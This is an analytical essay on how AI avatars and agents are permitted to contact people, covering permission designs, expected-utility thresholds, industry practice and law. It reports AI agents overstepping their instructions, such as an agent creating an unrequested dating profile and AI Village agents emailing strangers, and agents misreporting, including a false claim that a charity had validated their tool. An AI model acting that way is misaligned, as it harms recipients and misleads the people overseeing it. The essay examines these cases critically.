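But the agreement comes from software that has limited information about what it is agreeing to. According to MPAI's *A-User Control*, the control module does not interpret the surroundings or the counterpart, which is the job of the reasoning modules. It checks their reports against the goal it set, rather than against "a correctness it is not equipped to assess". If the language model mistakes a neighbour's door for the operator's and reports that it has chosen the right one, the report matches the goal and the control module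 has no independent way to detect the mistake.

The control module also does less checking than its position suggests. In the late November version, it sends the limits on the avatar's actions to the language model in advance. When it then sends the actions on, MPAI says it "does not validate them again". It can still refuse to send an action, but the specification does not require it to compare the action with the limits.

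The virtual world can enforce some limits itself by refusing actions for which the avatar lacks the rights. A locked door stays locked even if the language model fails to account for the rule against opening it. But the virtual world would not normally have access to an operator's private rules, such as keeping a home address secret or staying away from a former colleague, so these would depend on the language model following them.

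A developer could fix part of this with little work. Ordinary software can compare a payment with a spending limit, or search an outgoing message for a home address, without understanding the conversation. MPAI's draft allows such checks, and an operator choosing between products should ask whether the developer has added them.

There is also no evidence yet of how well the design works. MPAI's specification includes neither reference software nor a performance assessment for the control module. The conformance tests check whether messages have the right format, so a control module that agreed to everything could pass them. MPAI runs a demonstration avatar, Thalia, which converses and translates in a web browser, but the standards MPAI names as Thalia's basis do not include this architecture.

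### Walking up to a stranger

Suppose a museum has an avatar in a virtual square, and its operator instructs it to tell people about the evening tour. A woman is standing alone by a fountain. The language model directs the avatar to walk over and greet her.

In the early November version, the walk and the greeting reach the control module as part of a finished avatar. MPAI has the formation module turn any movement of the avatar's own body into animation, so the walk never becomes a separate request that the virtual world could reject. Opening the woman's front door would require such a request, so the virtual world could stop the avatar from opening her door but not from walking up to her.

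The control module could still stop the walk after it had begun, but nothing in this situation would prompt it to. It sets the other modules' goals, determines when to call on them again, and refers conflicts it cannot resolve to the operator. Here the goal was to tell people about the tour, and greeting the woman serves that goal. The operator therefore decides on this first contact only if the limits set in advance require it, such as a rule that the avatar must ask the operator before approaching anyone who has not spoken to it.

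Such a rule does not fit easily into the limits that the draft provides. The control module can specify which actions the language model may use, how many steps it may take, where it may act, with which rights, and how much it may spend. These limits could keep the avatar out of the square, but none of them concerns the person it approaches. A human command can refer to a particular individual, so an operator could use one to protect someone they know, but nobody can name a stranger in advance. An operator could express the rule in ordinary language, but would then rely on the language model to apply it.

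Later in November, MPAI added a description of the avatar's intended body movements, including "towards whom or what". A contact rule needs this information, but the language model sends the description to the formation module, and the control module afterwards receives a report on whether each gesture took place. The same page is also inconsistent about the walk. In one passage, the formation module turns the avatar's own movements into animation, as before, while in another it passes every such action to the control module unchanged. If MPAI settles on the second version, a control module could examine an approach to a stranger in the same way as an attempt to open her door.

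Even then, the avatar might make contact before it walked anywhere, because it can glance and change posture before the language model produces any output. It could turn towards the woman and meet her eye before any module had assessed whether to speak to her, and she might reasonably take that as the start of a conversation. A contact permission for an avatar with a body therefore has to cover looking and approaching as well as speaking.

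## Deciding whom the avatar may contact

In BodyChat, a chat system in which software added glances and gestures to typed words, users steered their avatars and decided whom to approach and when to leave (Vilhjálmsson and Cassell, 1998). Vilhjálmsson and Cassell took this division from ordinary conversation. Speakers choose whom to talk to and when to leave, but they do not choose to raise their eyebrows on a stressed word, though listeners notice if the eyebrows never move.

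### From a click to a greeting

Users of BodyChat had three controls over contact. They chose a partner by clicking on another avatar. They set a switch to show whether they were available to be approached by others. They typed a forward slash at the start of a message to show that they wanted to leave.

Suppose Anna clicks on Ben's avatar. Her avatar gives his a visual cue, and his responds according to whether Ben has set his switch to available. If he is unavailable, his avatar glances at hers briefly without changing its expression, and Anna should take the lack of attention as a no. If he is available, his avatar holds the glance and smiles. The two avatars then greet each other from a distance, with a nod or a toss of the head, raised eyebrows, a wave and a smile. They exchange a second greeting when they come close enough to talk, before either user has typed anything.

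Anna chose Ben, but his switch applied to everyone, so his avatar would have smiled and waved at whoever clicked on it. The switch was a standing permission, like the one Robb gave Muse, though it committed Ben to much less. The greeting could still go further than he expected. Vilhjálmsson and Cassell list an embrace among the possible behaviours for the second greeting, although the arms of their 1998 figures were still crude.

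If Ben is unavailable, his avatar turns Anna down automatically. However, Vilhjálmsson and Cassell don't describe anything that would stop her from typing to him anyway, and the availability switch doesn't affect a conversation already under way. Ben still has an advantage over most people who receive email from a personal agent, because an ordinary email address gives them no way to show in advance that they don't want to hear from strangers.

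To leave, Anna might type "/well, I have to go back to work". Her avatar looks around while it shows the words, so Ben sees that she wants to go. If he also starts his reply with a slash, the avatars wave goodbye. If he replies without one, the program cancels her attempt and the conversation continues. In the 1998 description, a conversation ended only when both users broke away in consecutive messages. *Fully Embodied Conversational Avatars* (Cassell and Vilhjálmsson, 1999) added a second way out, which let either user leave without the other's agreement by moving their avatar out of conversational range.

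### What the 1999 trial measured

In a trial of BodyChat, Cassell and Vilhjálmsson found that users felt more in control when software produced the gestures. Three groups of eight each used a different version. In the automatic version, software produced the gestures. In the manual version, users picked the same gestures from a menu, and in the combined version they could add menu gestures to the automatic ones. A further comparison used avatars that could move around but had no gestures or facial expressions.

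The participants had used text chat but never graphical chat. They had up to 45 minutes to meet the other users and learn as much about them as possible, and they could stop early after a short conversation with an experimenter. One experimenter played all four other users. Three had scripted personalities and life histories, and the fourth never responded when approached.

| Version | Mean time in conversation | Mean facts remembered |
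|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 1,111 seconds | 5.2 |
| Combined | 879 seconds | 4.5 |
| Manual | 671 seconds | 3.8 |
| No gestures | 988 seconds | Not given |

Participants rated control higher for the automatic version than for the manual and combined ones, but the rating came from two questions, one about their own control and one about the other users' control. A higher score could therefore partly mean that the experimenter seemed more in control.

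People rated the automatic avatar as more natural than the unanimated one, but the two did not differ significantly in how much control users seemed to have. This suggests another reading, that the menu reduced the feeling of control and the automation only avoided that loss. Cassell and Vilhjálmsson come close to this view when they write that users may get their sense of control mainly from what they type.

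The study is too small to show that the automatic and unanimated versions were equal. With about eight people per group, it was more likely to miss a fairly large difference than to detect it. Each participant used only one version, so nobody could compare them directly. The experimenter imitated each participant's conversational style and probably knew which version was running, which could have influenced the conversations.

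The user chose the partner in every version, so the trial did not test what happens when software decides whom to greet. It does give some support for letting software control how the avatar greets someone.

### Five kinds of contact permission

Personal agents can decide whom to contact. Suppose a wedding photographer, Leila, has an avatar that writes from her email account. It could answer couples who ask about dates, remind clients about unpaid invoices, introduce her to venues, or write to people who have just announced their engagement online. She can limit its contact with others in at least five ways.

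| Permission | What it prevents | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each message | Any message Leila would refuse after reading it | An interruption for every message, and delays while she is busy | A bad message goes out with her approval, which she gave without reading |
| Approve each new person | First contact with someone she has not chosen | One interruption per person | Someone she approved complains about a later message |
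| Reply only | All first contact | The avatar cannot send a reminder or warn a client about a problem | A harmful reply, or a "reply" to someone who never wrote |
| Approved list | Contact with anyone not on the list | Time spent keeping the list up to date | A message reaches someone she should have removed |
| Cap on number and subject | Large numbers of messages, and messages on other subjects | An urgent message may have to wait | A few bad messages within the cap, or an unexplained silence once the avatar reaches it |

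Approving messages one at a time gives Leila the most control over each one, provided she reads it. This approach suits a business that sends five messages a day better than one that sends two hundred.

If Leila approves each new person instead, the software needs a definition of "new". It may mistake a client who writes from a different address for a stranger, or a couple who share an address for one person. Even a venue manager who already exchanges emails with Leila about bookings might be surprised to get a message from her avatar on his private Instagram account. Her approval should therefore apply to a person on a particular channel, and preferably on a particular subject.

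Letting the avatar only reply to strangers seems the safest choice, though how safe it is depends on what counts as a reply. If a bride writes to Leila and copies in fourteen relatives, a reply to all reaches fourteen people who have never written to her. The avatar could also answer an enquiry from 2019, because the thread is technically still open. Leila could limit the avatar to answering the sender, within two weeks, on the subject the sender raised. Two avatars that both reply automatically could keep answering each other all night, so this permission also needs a cap on the number of messages.

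An approved list works well for a stable group, such as the ten venues where Leila often works, but badly for couples, because she does not yet know the names of most of her future clients. The list also goes out of date without warning. If a couple cancels in June and nobody removes them from the list, the avatar may still message them in July about the wedding timetable.

A daily cap on first messages limits the size of a mistake but still allows small ones, and twenty a day adds up to 7,300 a year. The cap is more reliable than the limit on subject, because an ordinary program can count messages, but a language model usually has to judge whether one is about wedding photography.

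Most operators will need a combination. Leila might let the avatar answer enquiries about dates and prices without asking her, let it send up to five messages a week to venues on her list, and require her approval for everything else. She would then check any message to engaged couples who had never contacted her, but would not spend her day on ordinary enquiries.

### What current agents ask before they write

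According to Futurism, OpenAI said that Operator, its 2025 agent for using websites, should ask for approval before any significant action, such as sending an email. In 2026 the approval step remains common, but some users can remove it.

A ChatGPT plugin for Apple's Messages program, for example, can read and search the user's conversations and send texts. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by The Daily Wire, ChatGPT by default "asks the user to approve the message and recipients before sending". Showing the recipients matters as much as showing the text, because a harmless message about a surprise party would spoil the surprise if it went to the guest of honour. Users can instead grant persistent approval, which lets ChatGPT send messages without asking, but OpenAI warns them about this setting and advises them to watch for mistakes. A company's administrator can also disable the plugin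 for staff.

OpenAI's dots leave more of the division to the user, who chooses what a dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. A dot also looks for useful things to do while its user is away. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that this background research uses read-only tools. This strongly limits contact, because software that can only read a mailbox cannot send anything from it, whatever the language model outputs.

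The limit no longer applies once the dot moves from research to action. Users can then use Custom Rules to require approval for an action or block it. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts. Such a check might catch a message that breaks a rule, but it does not replace the user's decision about which strangers a dot may approach.

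Most of the examples OpenAI uses to advertise dots involve people or businesses the user already knows. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes one in which an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, a dot notices that a shop has cut the price of a television its user recently bought, and starts a refund request once the user approves. In both examples, the user approves a single message that the recipient has some reason to expect.

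According to the December announcement, a dot can also keep looking for leads as a user's business grows. A lead is a possible customer, often someone who has never heard of the business. The dot can find leads without contacting them, but a request like "find me some customers" could easily cover both. The user should therefore decide beforehand whether the dot may write to the people it finds.

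Wu and colleagues, citing Meta's product page, report that Meta's Muse seeks permission for actions such as sending messages or making purchases. As the keyboard sale showed, one answer to such a request could cover every later reply on Marketplace. Wu and colleagues also describe Grok Bot, from xAI, which works through applications and returns to the user when it needs approval, and Cue, which plans to give agents their own email, phone, computer and wallet within boundaries that the user sets. A separate email address may help a recipient see that a message did not come directly from a person, but it does not limit whom the agent can write to.

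Default settings can also determine whom the avatar may contact before the user has thought about it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that app permissions determine when ChatGPT can read from a connected account or act on the user's behalf. Users can set a default for their whole account before they connect a particular app. Someone who chose a permissive default with a calendar in mind might later connect a mailbox and find that the same default applies to it. It would take users a minute to check the permission each time they add an app.

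Most of these settings apply to a kind of action or an app, but Leila mainly cares about what kind of person her avatar contacts. She would let it email a venue but not a couple who have never heard of her. Before relying on a Custom Rule to make that distinction, she should test it with a few friends whose addresses are new to the avatar.

### When to send, ask or stay silent

A fixed permission treats every message of a given kind alike. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a more flexible approach in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that worked with a user's email and calendar. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to arrange a meeting. Based on that estimate, it could start scheduling on its own, ask whether the user wanted help, or do nothing.

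Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then for each option

expected utility = p × (utility if wanted) + (1 − p) × (utility if unwanted).

Suppose a couple asked Leila for prices last spring and never booked. Her avatar has drafted a friendly message to them, and it must decide whether to send it, ask her first, or stay silent. She gives the outcomes these utilities:

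| Option | Contact is wanted | Contact is unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Send | 1 | −3 |
| Ask Leila | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Stay silent | 0.4 | 1 |

When the contact is wanted, sending the message is worth 1, and asking her first is worth slightly less because it takes some of her time. Staying silent loses a possible booking, though she might still write to the couple later. When the contact is unwanted, staying silent is best. Asking still takes some of her time, but she can refuse. Sending an unwanted message is by far the worst outcome.

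The expected utilities are therefore:

- Send: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3
- Ask: 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.2p
- Stay silent: 0.4p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p

Asking is better than silence when 0.7 + 0.2p is greater than 1 − 0.6p, which means p is above 0.375. Sending is better than asking when 4p − 3 is greater than 0.7 + 0.2p, which means p is above 3.7/3.8, or about 0.974. The avatar should therefore stay silent when p is below 0.375, ask when p is between 0.375 and about 0.974, and send only when p is higher.

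The range for asking is wide because a question does so little harm compared with a mistake. Sending without asking gains only 0.1 over asking if the contact is wanted, but loses 3.7 if it is unwanted. The avatar must consider the contact at least 37 times as likely to be wanted as unwanted before it sends without asking. If it could not ask Leila, it would send whenever p was above about 0.87 and stay silent otherwise.

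The range shrinks if the avatar asks too often. After her fortieth question of the day, Leila might value asking at only 0.6 if the contact is wanted and 0.4 if it is not. The avatar should then ask only when the probability that the contact is wanted is between 75% and about 89.5%. It would stay silent in many cases where it used to ask, and in some others it would send the message without asking. An operator annoyed by the questions may welcome getting fewer of them and not notice that the avatar is sending more messages without asking.

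The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of p. Suppose the avatar estimates a 98% chance that Leila would want each message in a group, but she would have wanted only 90% of them. The avatar sends them all, and their average utility is 4 × 0.9 − 3, or 0.6. Asking her first would have given 0.88. Leila can detect overconfidence by comparing the avatar's estimates with her answers when it asks. But the avatar doesn't ask about messages above the sending threshold, where an error would do the most harm, so she has no answers to compare there. One solution is to have the avatar ask about a random sample of those messages, perhaps one in twenty.

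### Whose utilities they are

For LookOut, "wanted" meant that the user wanted help with scheduling. An unneeded calendar window mainly bothered the user, so it made sense to consider only the user's goals. But a message affects at least two people, who may want different things. Leila may be certain that she wants to write to the couple, but they may have separated in August and dread any mention of the wedding.

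The avatar can ask Leila whether she wants the message sent, but she may know no better than the avatar how the couple will receive it. The avatar cannot ask the couple without contacting them. The operator's approval therefore cannot settle questions about whether the couple consent to hearing from an avatar.

The choice of utilities can hide this difference. In the example, Leila gave an unwanted message a value of −3, and she may have been thinking of the couple's feelings, her reputation, or both. Another operator could choose a different number. A provider might set one number for all its customers, or leave the balance to the language model's training. Then nobody could inspect the utilities directly, and an operator could only infer them from what the avatar does.

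Suppose a company wants its avatar to sell photo albums to 10,000 strangers, of whom 1% would welcome the offer. The company values a welcome message at 1, and an unwelcome message or no message at 0. With these values, the avatar should write to anyone who has any chance of being interested. It sends all 10,000 messages, and the company's total is 100.

Suppose that each unwelcome message also does 0.05 of harm to its recipient, one twentieth of what a welcome message is worth to the company. The 9,900 unwelcome messages then do 495 of harm in total, and the overall result falls from 100 to −395. With this harm included, the avatar should write only to people who have more than about a 4.8% chance of welcoming the message. A small annoyance to each recipient is enough to make the campaign harmful overall, even though it still looks worthwhile to a company that counts only its own gains.

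A company does not know how much an interruption will harm a stranger, but that is a poor reason to count the harm as zero, since zero is also an estimate and almost certainly too low. The harm varies a great deal. Most recipients would delete an unwanted offer in two seconds, but a recently widowed man might find an advertisement for wedding albums painful.

A company may consider recipients' interests indirectly, because complaints can damage its reputation. However, this protects only people who complain and can tell who contacted them. A company that uses a new name for each campaign would risk little damage to its reputation.

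For these reasons, expected utility works better within fixed limits than in place of them. If a person has asked to be left alone, the avatar should not weigh that request against the value of a sale. BodyChat's availability switch let people indicate whether they were open to conversation, regardless of how much the other user wanted to talk. A contact permission can similarly rule out certain people first, then let the avatar use Horvitz's rule to decide whether to send a message, ask or stay silent for everyone else.

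### A dating profile on MoltMatch

An avatar can also act without asking the person it represents. In February 2026, Agence France-Presse reported on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where AI agents look for matches for their users. A computer science student had set up an agent with the open-source software OpenClaw and wanted it to explore its capabilities and join platforms for agents. He said it made him a MoltMatch profile and began screening possible partners, although he had not told it to. He also said the profile did not portray him authentically.

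If his account is accurate, the agent's instruction was broad enough to be stretched to include a dating site, but that does not make the profile a reasonable guess about what he wanted. With the utilities in Leila's example, the agent would have had to be more than 97% sure before acting without asking. An instruction to explore platforms for agents does not justify nearly that much confidence that someone wants to date through one. The student was both the operator and the represented person, so the agent could have settled the matter by asking him.

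A rule that covers only outgoing messages might not have stopped the agent from making the profile. Publishing a profile lets strangers know that someone is looking for a partner and invites them to write, without sending a message to anyone in particular. An agent allowed only to reply could have made the profile and then answered everyone who responded. A contact permission therefore needs to cover opening accounts and publishing profiles in the represented person's name.

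Agence France-Presse also found a MoltMatch profile that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent. In a case like hers, the approval has to come from the person in the photographs, because the operator is someone else.

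## What the person contacted is owed

An operator can decide whom an avatar may contact, but can't consent to the contact on that person's behalf. On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent sent an unsolicited email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. Pike wrote on the social network Bluesky that he could not remember the last time he had been so angry.

### A thank-you nobody asked for

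The email came from AI Village, an experiment in which language models from several companies pursue a goal together, each with its own computer and email account. The non-profit Sage runs it. On 22 December the organisers asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own page on that week, reports "hundreds" of unrequested emails. The page also has a day-by-day summary written by a language model, with a warning that it may be inaccurate. According to the summary, the agents had counted 157 acts by Christmas Day and had received one clearly positive reply, from a woman with a chair-caning business.

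Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the email to Pike from the project's logs. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, found his address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which displays the author's email. It wrote six paragraphs, sent them, and checked that the email had gone out by confirming that the number of messages in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. The log entries contain no attempt to work out whether Pike would want the email.

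No human approved the email. The organisers had set the goal and supplied the accounts, and the agents chose the recipients and the words.

The email named the model as its sender, mentioned AI Village, and ended with a notice that Pike was interacting with an AI system whose conversations were public by default. This disclosure did not make the contact welcome. Pike was even in a worse position than the recipient of an ordinary letter, because any complaint he sent back might appear online.

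The organisers had seen a similar problem that autumn. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which the agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Many contained false claims. For example, after the charity Heifer International declined a tool the agents had built, one agent wrote that Heifer had validated it and was deploying it globally.

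Willison thinks the real fault was letting the agents write to strangers without human review, since everyone should expect agents to make mistakes. He thinks Tekofsky's article misses this point by focusing mainly on whether the agents were lying. A reviewer who knew what Heifer had answered would have caught that false claim. But the email to Pike contained no obvious falsehood, so a reviewer could have stopped it only by asking whether Pike wanted it.

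On 26 December Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time, but conceded that the change should probably have come sooner. Willison first thought a written instruction was a weaker remedy than taking away the email accounts. He then realised that an agent with a web browser could register a new account, so the organisers needed the instruction even if they removed the accounts.

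The project has since replaced the ban with an approval step. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that an agent that wants to contact a real person must submit the recipient and the content, and the organisers approve the request only if they expect the message to provide "substantial value to the human recipient". They introduced the system because agents often overestimated that value or did not consider it. Replies and contact with AI systems outside the project do not need approval.

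This is a better test than asking whether the operator wants the message sent, because it considers the recipient's interests, though it still relies on the organisers' guess about them. The exemption for other AI systems also has a gap, since an email to someone else's agent may reach the human who runs it, who has not asked for it either.

Recipients can reduce the guesswork by publishing their own terms. Scientific Python offers software projects a ready-made policy that refuses unsolicited AI-generated contributions and bars autonomous agents altogether. Pike had no equivalent for his inbox. Such a policy serves much the same purpose as the availability switch in BodyChat, but it works only if the agent or its operator reads it.

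### When the avatar writes to its own user

An avatar may also write first to its own user. The user is then the person contacted, and the company that provides the avatar usually decides whether it may make contact.

In 2025, Meta tested unsolicited messages from chatbots made in AI Studio, its tool for creating AI characters. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) relayed a Business Insider report based on documents from the contractor Alignerr. In a sample message from those documents, a film-themed chatbot asks whether the user has discovered any new soundtracks and offers recommendations for the next movie night.

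Meta confirmed the test and described its limits. According to heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*, a chatbot may follow up only within 14 days after the user starts a conversation, and only if the user has asked at least five questions in that time. The Decoder puts the threshold at five messages of any kind. If the user ignores the follow-up, the chatbot does not send another.

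Treating silence as a refusal is a good rule, and stricter than what most shops do once they have a customer's email address. The five-message threshold is weaker, because someone who took part in one conversation may not want another. A user who sent five messages complaining about the film recommendations would meet it. If Meta applies the limit to each chatbot separately, someone who tried twenty characters in a fortnight could hear from all twenty.

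A user also needs a way to refuse contact altogether. Meta had earlier run 28 AI characters of its own on its platforms. It removed them in early 2025 after a controversy in which some people found they could not block the characters, a problem Meta attributed to a bug.

The main argument for letting an avatar write first is that people forget things and do not always ask for help when they need it. *ComPeer* (2024) tested this idea with a chatbot for people under stress. It split 24 participants into two groups, each of which chatted with a different version of the chatbot every day for a week. One version only replied, while the other could also write first, for instance to ask whether the user had recovered from an illness.

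The twelve people in the second group received 202 unprompted messages, about 17 each, and rated them 5.19 out of 7 for satisfaction on average. Stress fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Over the week, the second group felt more relief but felt less strongly that the chatbot was making an effort to help them. One participant said he had come to take its care for granted.

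These participants had volunteered, helped to design the chatbot's personality and agreed to talk to it daily. The study therefore suggests that people can like unprompted messages they have signed up for, but it doesn't show that people like them in general. In 124 of the 202 messages, the chatbot wrote about its own supposed life, including a delicious breakfast and an evening of karaoke with friends. Participants seemed to prefer the messages about themselves, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

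The argument against unprompted messages is that they may serve the company's purposes rather than the user's. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes Alignerr's guidelines, which state that the project would "provide value for users" and help improve "re-engagement and user retention". Those aims can conflict. The users a company most wants to reach are those who have lost interest in its chatbot, and they gain nothing from a message designed to bring them back.

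For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) recorded every step from registration to cancelling a subscription in five popular companion apps, which simulate friends or partners. They found "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company at the expense of the user's welfare, in all five. In one app, Linky, users receive unprompted messages from strangers and cannot tell whether these are humans or AI characters. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a separate audit in which five of six apps answered a user's goodbye with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt. These tactics significantly increased engagement.

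Evidence of lasting harm is less direct. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. But nearly two thirds of the users had dropped out, and the study did not separate users whose chatbots wrote first from those whose chatbots waited for them to write. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also summarises a trial with 183 people, which found after a further four weeks that word games had been more habit-forming than an AI companion.

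A company may lose little by making its avatars less intrusive. *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026) compared two robot systems, one of which balanced engaging people against the risk of intruding on them. Participants gave that system an average intrusiveness rating of 1.91, against 2.88 for the other, while their engagement was almost the same (3.57 and 3.64). These results suggest that an avatar can be engaging without being pushy, but the study sessions were too short to show the effect on a company's revenue over a year.

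Ideally, users can choose which kinds of unprompted messages they receive, and can stop them without giving up the service. Someone might want a reminder about an unpaid invoice but not a conversation about soundtracks.

### Where the law limits first contact

Most laws on unrequested contact depend on the channel and the purpose of the message. In the United States, the strictest rule applies to telephone calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids most calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has consented beforehand. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which administers the Act, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The Commission's rules also require the message to begin by identifying the person or business responsible for the call.

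In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that courts hearing private lawsuits under the Act need not follow the Commission's interpretation of it. A judge could therefore reject the Commission's ruling on AI voices, although it is hard to see how a synthetic voice could not be artificial.

American law is much more permissive about email. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allows a business to email advertisements without prior consent if it offers a way to opt out and honours a refusal within ten business days. The company in the earlier example could email 10,000 strangers to offer them wedding albums, but it would need their consent before its avatar phoned them. The email to Pike advertised nothing for sale, so even these limits probably did not apply to it. In the European Union, the ePrivacy Directive generally requires a business to get consent before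 sending marketing email to an individual, with an exception for existing customers.

Recent laws on companion chatbots deal mostly with what happens after a conversation starts. New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines companions to cover systems that ask "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions". It does not forbid these questions, but it requires the company to tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours after that, that they are not communicating with a human. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice where a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, and regular reminders for users known to be minors.

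Washington State's House Bill 2225, from the 2026 session, comes closer to regulating first contact. Its list of manipulative techniques that companion chatbots should not use on minors includes reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship. A follow-up message from a companion chatbot would often fit that description.

China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would require providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and would bar services offering emotional companionship from obstructing users who want to leave. A duty to let users leave is close to a limit on contacting them first, because a message sent an hour after someone has left can have the same purpose as a plea to stay.

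### Who is speaking, for whom, and who has read it

Someone contacted by an avatar may need to know that the message comes from software, whom the software represents, and whether the person represented has seen the message. A message can disclose one of these facts without the others.

| Message | Is software speaking? | Whom does it represent? | Has that person seen the words? |
|---|---|---|---|
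| The thank-you email to Pike | Disclosed | AI Village, though it was signed with the model's name | Not disclosed |
| Muse's reply to Usman | Not disclosed | Robb, through his account | Not disclosed |
| AI replies that Meta provides for businesses | Disclosed by a label | The business | Not disclosed |

Willison notes that the signature on the Pike email misled some people into blaming Anthropic, which makes the model but was not involved in the experiment. The label in the last row comes from a Meta help page (2025), which says such replies will be marked as "generated by AI".

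The third fact matters because readers use a message as evidence about its sender. Paul Graham, co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, gets many emails from founders that he recognises as AI-written. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), he says he has never knowingly finished reading one signed by a human, because "It feels like being lied to". Some of those founders presumably read and approved their emails, but that does not fully answer his complaint, because an investor reads a founder's email partly to judge how the founder thinks. A buyer asking whether a keyboard is still available only needs the seller to take responsibility for the answer.

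Friedman and Hasler raise a harder case, in which a proxy takes over for a few seconds to hide that a colleague has answered a phone call. They ask whether this is acceptable if the other people in the meeting do not know. They note that staff in online support chats already switch between typing and using a chatbot, and conclude that people can accept unclear transitions in at least some contexts. This is weak evidence, because customers can hardly object to a switch they have not noticed.

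The length of the absence matters less than what happens during it. Nobody loses much if a proxy nods for ten seconds while someone describes their holiday plans. But Friedman and Hasler also describe a meeting in which everyone is seated and the boss asks those willing to take on a task to remain seated. The proxy fails to recognize the request, so it stays seated and appears to volunteer, even if its owner has instructed it never to accept tasks.

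*From Role to Person* proposes a rule that would settle this. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) write that "twin agents", which represent a particular employee's knowledge and views to colleagues while that employee is unavailable, should "never" impersonate the person or commit actions on their behalf. Under this rule, the boss could not treat the proxy's staying in its chair as an answer. But he can follow the rule only if he knows he is looking at a proxy, so an agent that may not commit its owner must also reveal that it is an agent.

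Even then, a colleague may not know how much to trust the agent. Suppose a twin agent surprises an engineer by telling him that his absent colleague Priya would oppose a redesign. The agent's model of Priya may be wrong, the language model may have made something up, or he may not know Priya's opinion as well as he thought. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that he cannot tell from the outside which explanation is right. They add that doubting the agent may be socially awkward, because it can look like doubting Priya.

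A label marking the message as AI-generated would not help the engineer much. Andersson and Elmqvist therefore want the agent to separate what the person it represents wrote from what the software has inferred, and to show its source where it has one. If the agent can point to a paragraph in Priya's project brief, the engineer can read it. Their argument comes from conversations during the design of such a system, and they have not yet tested whether these aids help people better judge how much to trust the agent.

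The ban on commitments suits an agent that passes on knowledge, but it would rule out much of what people want from a personal agent. An avatar selling a keyboard, for example, has to be able to accept an offer. Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, allow an agent to make commitments for someone if that person has separately authorised it. In their example, permission to draft a designer's emails should not extend to accepting contracts for her. They also argue that people affected by an action should be able to find out whether it came from the person represented, the software, a person using the software, or an institution relying on its output.

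European law requires less than this. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Under it, companies that provide AI systems intended to interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The information must be clear and must come no later than the first interaction. Companies are exempt where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

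This duty falls on the provider, so an avatar's operator cannot waive it by asking for a casual, human tone. The duty also seems to protect a buyer who chats with a seller's agent, although the buyer is not the agent's user. It is less clear how the paragraph applies when software drafts a message and a human reads and sends it, because the recipient is then arguably dealing with the human. The paragraph does not require the avatar to disclose whom it represents or whether that person has seen the message.

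Another paragraph of Article 50 covers deepfakes, which are generated or altered images, sound or video that falsely appear authentic. The "deployer", whoever uses an AI system to make one, must disclose that the content is artificial. An avatar with an employee's face and voice could easily fall under this rule. But the Act's definition of deployer excludes people who use the system for a personal, non-professional activity. A firm that sends a video avatar to a client would therefore have this duty, but a man who sends one to a family party would not.

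### Checking what an avatar may do

Once the person contacted knows that an avatar represents someone, they may want to know what it is allowed to agree to. Asking the avatar is a poor way to find out. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of AI agents under adversarial testing, found that the agents repeatedly misrepresented human intent and authority.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the user issue a digital credential instead. Their design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the technical standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". It uses three signed records. One identifies the user, another identifies and describes the agent, and the third is a delegation that links the two and states what the agent may do.

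Suppose Leila, the wedding photographer, wants her avatar to hire a hall for an exhibition. She signs in with an identity provider, which vouches for her, and issues a delegation that allows this avatar to book one hall for up to £2,000 before the end of March. When the avatar contacts a venue, the venue's software checks the signatures to confirm that nobody has forged or altered the records. It also checks that the delegation covers the booking and has not expired, and that Leila has not revoked it.

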